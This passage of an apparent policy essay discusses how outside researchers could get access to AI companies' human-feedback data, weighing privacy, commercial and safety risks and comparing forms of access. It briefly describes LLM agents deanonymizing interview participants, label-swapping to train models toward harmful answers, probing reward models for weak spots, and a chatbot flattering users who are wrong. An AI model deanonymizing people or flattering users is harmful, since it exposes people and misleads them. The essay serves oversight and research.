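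*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) then examined 5,000 of the conversations and found that the clean-up had missed a lot of personal information. An automatic detector found some in more than 70% of users' queries. That figure overstates the danger, because it includes the names of organisations and of people who may be fictional, but the researchers also found a real passport number. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a detector of names and numbers isn't built to catch. WildChat's creators removed more details after researchers told them.

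AI has also made it cheaper to identify people. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave a model with web search the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned a publication, and it found the publication in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a second successful attack on the same interviews using a different method, though it is uncertain how many of the matches were right.

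Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to find, so the same attack would probably identify a smaller share of ordinary chatbot users. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details only as "an additional courtesy". But people can't easily judge what they are agreeing to, because the tools for identifying them keep improving and a scientist's next paper may make an anonymous interview identifiable.

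### Comparisons by paid annotators

Many comparisons involve no user. If an annotator invents a customer with a broken boiler and picks the better of two replies, the record contains no user's private information, though it may reveal something about the annotator. A company can also ask annotators for permission to publish before they start, which is much easier than asking millions of users afterwards. The two public datasets that describe their annotators were both collected with precautions. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), PRISM's participants gave informed consent and had their personal information removed, and Community Alignment's participants were told to stay anonymous.

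Annotators can still be identified. Suppose a dataset records five age groups, two genders, four levels of education, five political positions and five ethnic groups, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. With 600 annotators from one country, many would be the only person with their combination, so a colleague might recognise them.

Leaving out these columns helps less than it might seem. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that annotators' answers to apparently harmless survey questions predicted their race and gender much better than chance. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) advises extra care with published demographics for the same reason. But removing everything about the annotators would make the data useless for finding out whose views a model had learned. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends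 publishing each annotator's judgements separately, preferably anonymously, with demographic details where this can be done responsibly. A company could publish the judgements with only one or two broad details about each annotator, and give only approved researchers access to the rest.

### Commercial costs

The most obvious commercial cost is losing some of the value of comparisons that companies spend heavily to collect, though it is less clear how much they would lose by sharing them. Anthropic, NVIDIA and Meta have all published comparisons and kept building models, but they chose what to publish and presumably held back whatever mattered most to them. Their releases are good evidence that companies can share some feedback data at little commercial cost, but that may not be true of the rest.

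Comparisons also lose value as models change, so publishing them a year or two late would protect much of the investment. A delay would protect the annotators' instructions less, because they could stay useful for longer.

A competitor could also copy the data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, argues that a rival might steal a reward model to avoid paying for human judgements. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that competitors could use leaked chat logs to recreate a product cheaply. Neither measures the effect. Singh and colleagues' training experiment with Arena data comes closer to measuring it, and provides moderately strong evidence that conversations are worth copying, but little evidence about the value of people's choices between answers. Cheap AI feedback also gives competitors less reason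 to steal human judgements.

There is better evidence that developers will tune their models to preferences they know about, as they appear to have done on Arena. This matters most when a public ranking depends on those preferences. A company's private comparisons don't determine any ranking, so publishing them would create this problem mainly if a regulator or customer began using them as a test. Whoever ran the test could then keep some of the comparisons secret.

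Companies may also worry about their reputation. Nicholas notes that usage data might reveal people using a product for unsavoury purposes. This could harm the company, but it is a weak reason for secrecy because the public has an interest in knowing about such uses.

### Harmful content and attacks

Comparisons about dangerous requests often contain a dangerous answer that the annotator rejected, so publishing the comparisons would also publish those answers. Some datasets of this kind, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, are already public, but they contain answers from old and fairly weak models. A rejected answer from a current model could contain instructions that work.

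Someone could also reverse the labels and train a model to prefer the harmful answers. Label-swapping experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Movva and colleagues are fairly strong evidence that this would affect a model. But an attacker can already do this with public datasets, so another release would add little unless its harmful answers were much more capable.

Instructions and reward models carry a different risk, because they could help attackers as well as auditors. *SoK* argues that they could help both groups but doesn't test either claim. If both claims are right, controlling who gets access makes more sense than refusing everyone. A company could limit the number of queries, log them, and give itself time to fix a weakness before a researcher publishes it.

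### Forms of access

The table compares seven ways for outsiders to learn from feedback data or the conversations behind it. The research licence in the second row is PRISM's, which lets anyone reuse what participants wrote but allows only non-commercial use of the models' answers.

| Remedy | Real example | Questions it can answer | Remaining risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | HH-RLHF | What annotators chose, and what a reward model learns from their choices | Nobody can recall the copies | The company that bought the judgements |
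| Research licence | PRISM | The same, and how groups of people differ if the data describes them | People may ignore the terms | The team that collected the data, and its funders |
| Secure analysis room | The US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved researchers study confidential records | Almost any question about the records, including those that require reading them | A careless or dishonest visitor | The data's owner and the researchers' institutions |
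| Reward-model queries | Christian and colleagues' tests of ten public reward models | Which answers the reward favours, but not which people taught it to | Attackers could look for weak spots, and rivals could train on the scores | The company provides the computing, unless it charges for it |
| Published summaries | OpenAI's study of a million messages | How common a kind of use or reaction is | The company picks the questions and the method | The company |
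| Data donated by users | Don-Yehiya and colleagues' browser extension | How volunteers use and rate chatbots | Volunteers are unusual, and may share other people's secrets | Researchers build the tool, and users give their time |
| Independent collection | WildChat for conversations, HUMAINE for comparisons | How people use or judge models | It can't show how a company's own annotators judged, and participants may reveal too much | Whoever collects the data |

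The options that pose the least risk to users' privacy also tell outsiders the least about a particular company. Nicholas recommends that companies let users donate their data, publish statistics about how people use their products, and pilot direct access for researchers. Donations raise few privacy concerns, but people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble other users. Published statistics are safe for privacy but hard to check. *AI Fiction in the Wild* states that much of what companies have published about usage is high-level, and that there is reason to doubt it.

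One technique that Nicholas mentions, differential privacy, can make summaries safer by adding random noise to each published number. It guarantees that swapping one person's data for another's barely changes the chance of any result:

P(result with Anna's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with Ben's data instead)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. Suppose each annotator has judged 50 pairs, and a researcher asks how often people chose the more flattering answer. One person can change the count by up to 50, so at ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with a typical size of about 71 judgements. That would shift the result by about 0.05 percentage points for 3,000 annotators (150,000 judgements), but by about 7 points for 20 annotators (1,000 judgements), which could hide a real difference. The noise therefore distorts findings about small groups the most, and their views are also the easiest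 to lose in an average.

Summaries also don't help researchers who need to read the text itself, for instance to tell honest doubt from evasion. They would have to read it in a secure room.

### How a study could run

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether users reward a company's chatbot for agreeing with them when they are wrong. Controlled access could work like this:

1. The company publishes a catalogue of its feedback data, with dates, sizes, the version of the model and the version of the instructions, but no conversations.
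2. The researcher picks a sample from the catalogue and writes the analysis using invented records in the same format.
3. The company runs the analysis on the real data and returns only the totals. If the results are unclear, the researcher reads a few hundred of the conversations in a secure room.
4. Someone checks the results for personal details and trade secrets within a fixed time, and the researcher publishes the findings along with the code.

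The second step has a precedent in the copyright case. OpenAI gave the publishers a list of conversations with basic details such as dates, and the publishers chose nearly 20 million from it. OpenAI therefore couldn't pick only the conversations that made it look good, though it did prepare the list.

If the study also had to show that the ratings caused the flattery, the company would need to train a second model without those ratings. Training it would cost far more than running a few queries, so outsiders could reasonably ask for it only when a simpler analysis had found a serious problem.

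### Who chooses the researchers

A company that runs its own access scheme can choose who scrutinises it. It might approve researchers it expects to be friendly, delay the others, or forbid awkward questions. Even honest researchers might soften their conclusions to be invited back. The public could then be worse off than with no access at all, because a favourable study by an approved outsider is more convincing than the company's own claims.

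A regulator, rather than the AI company, could choose which researchers get access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers may see a large platform's private data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it can't simply refuse. A similar rule for AI companies would address much of the objection to letting them choose, but the process would be slower, and the regulator might be short of staff or have political reasons to favour some studies over others.

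Even without a law, a company could give up some control by letting an independent panel approve requests, publishing every refusal with the reason, and promising in the contract that it may remove secrets from a paper but not block its conclusions. Researchers would also be freer to criticise the company if someone else funded them. The company could still leave records out of the catalogue. Donated conversations and independently collected data offer a partial check, since a large unexplained difference from the company's figures would be a reason to investigate.

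Companies have good reasons to turn some people away, most obviously a competitor's employees. Yet several of the researchers who exposed private testing on Arena worked for Cohere, which competes there. A complete ban on competitors would have kept out some of the people with the most reason to look for problems. The panel could instead let competitors' employees propose an analysis and have someone else run it.
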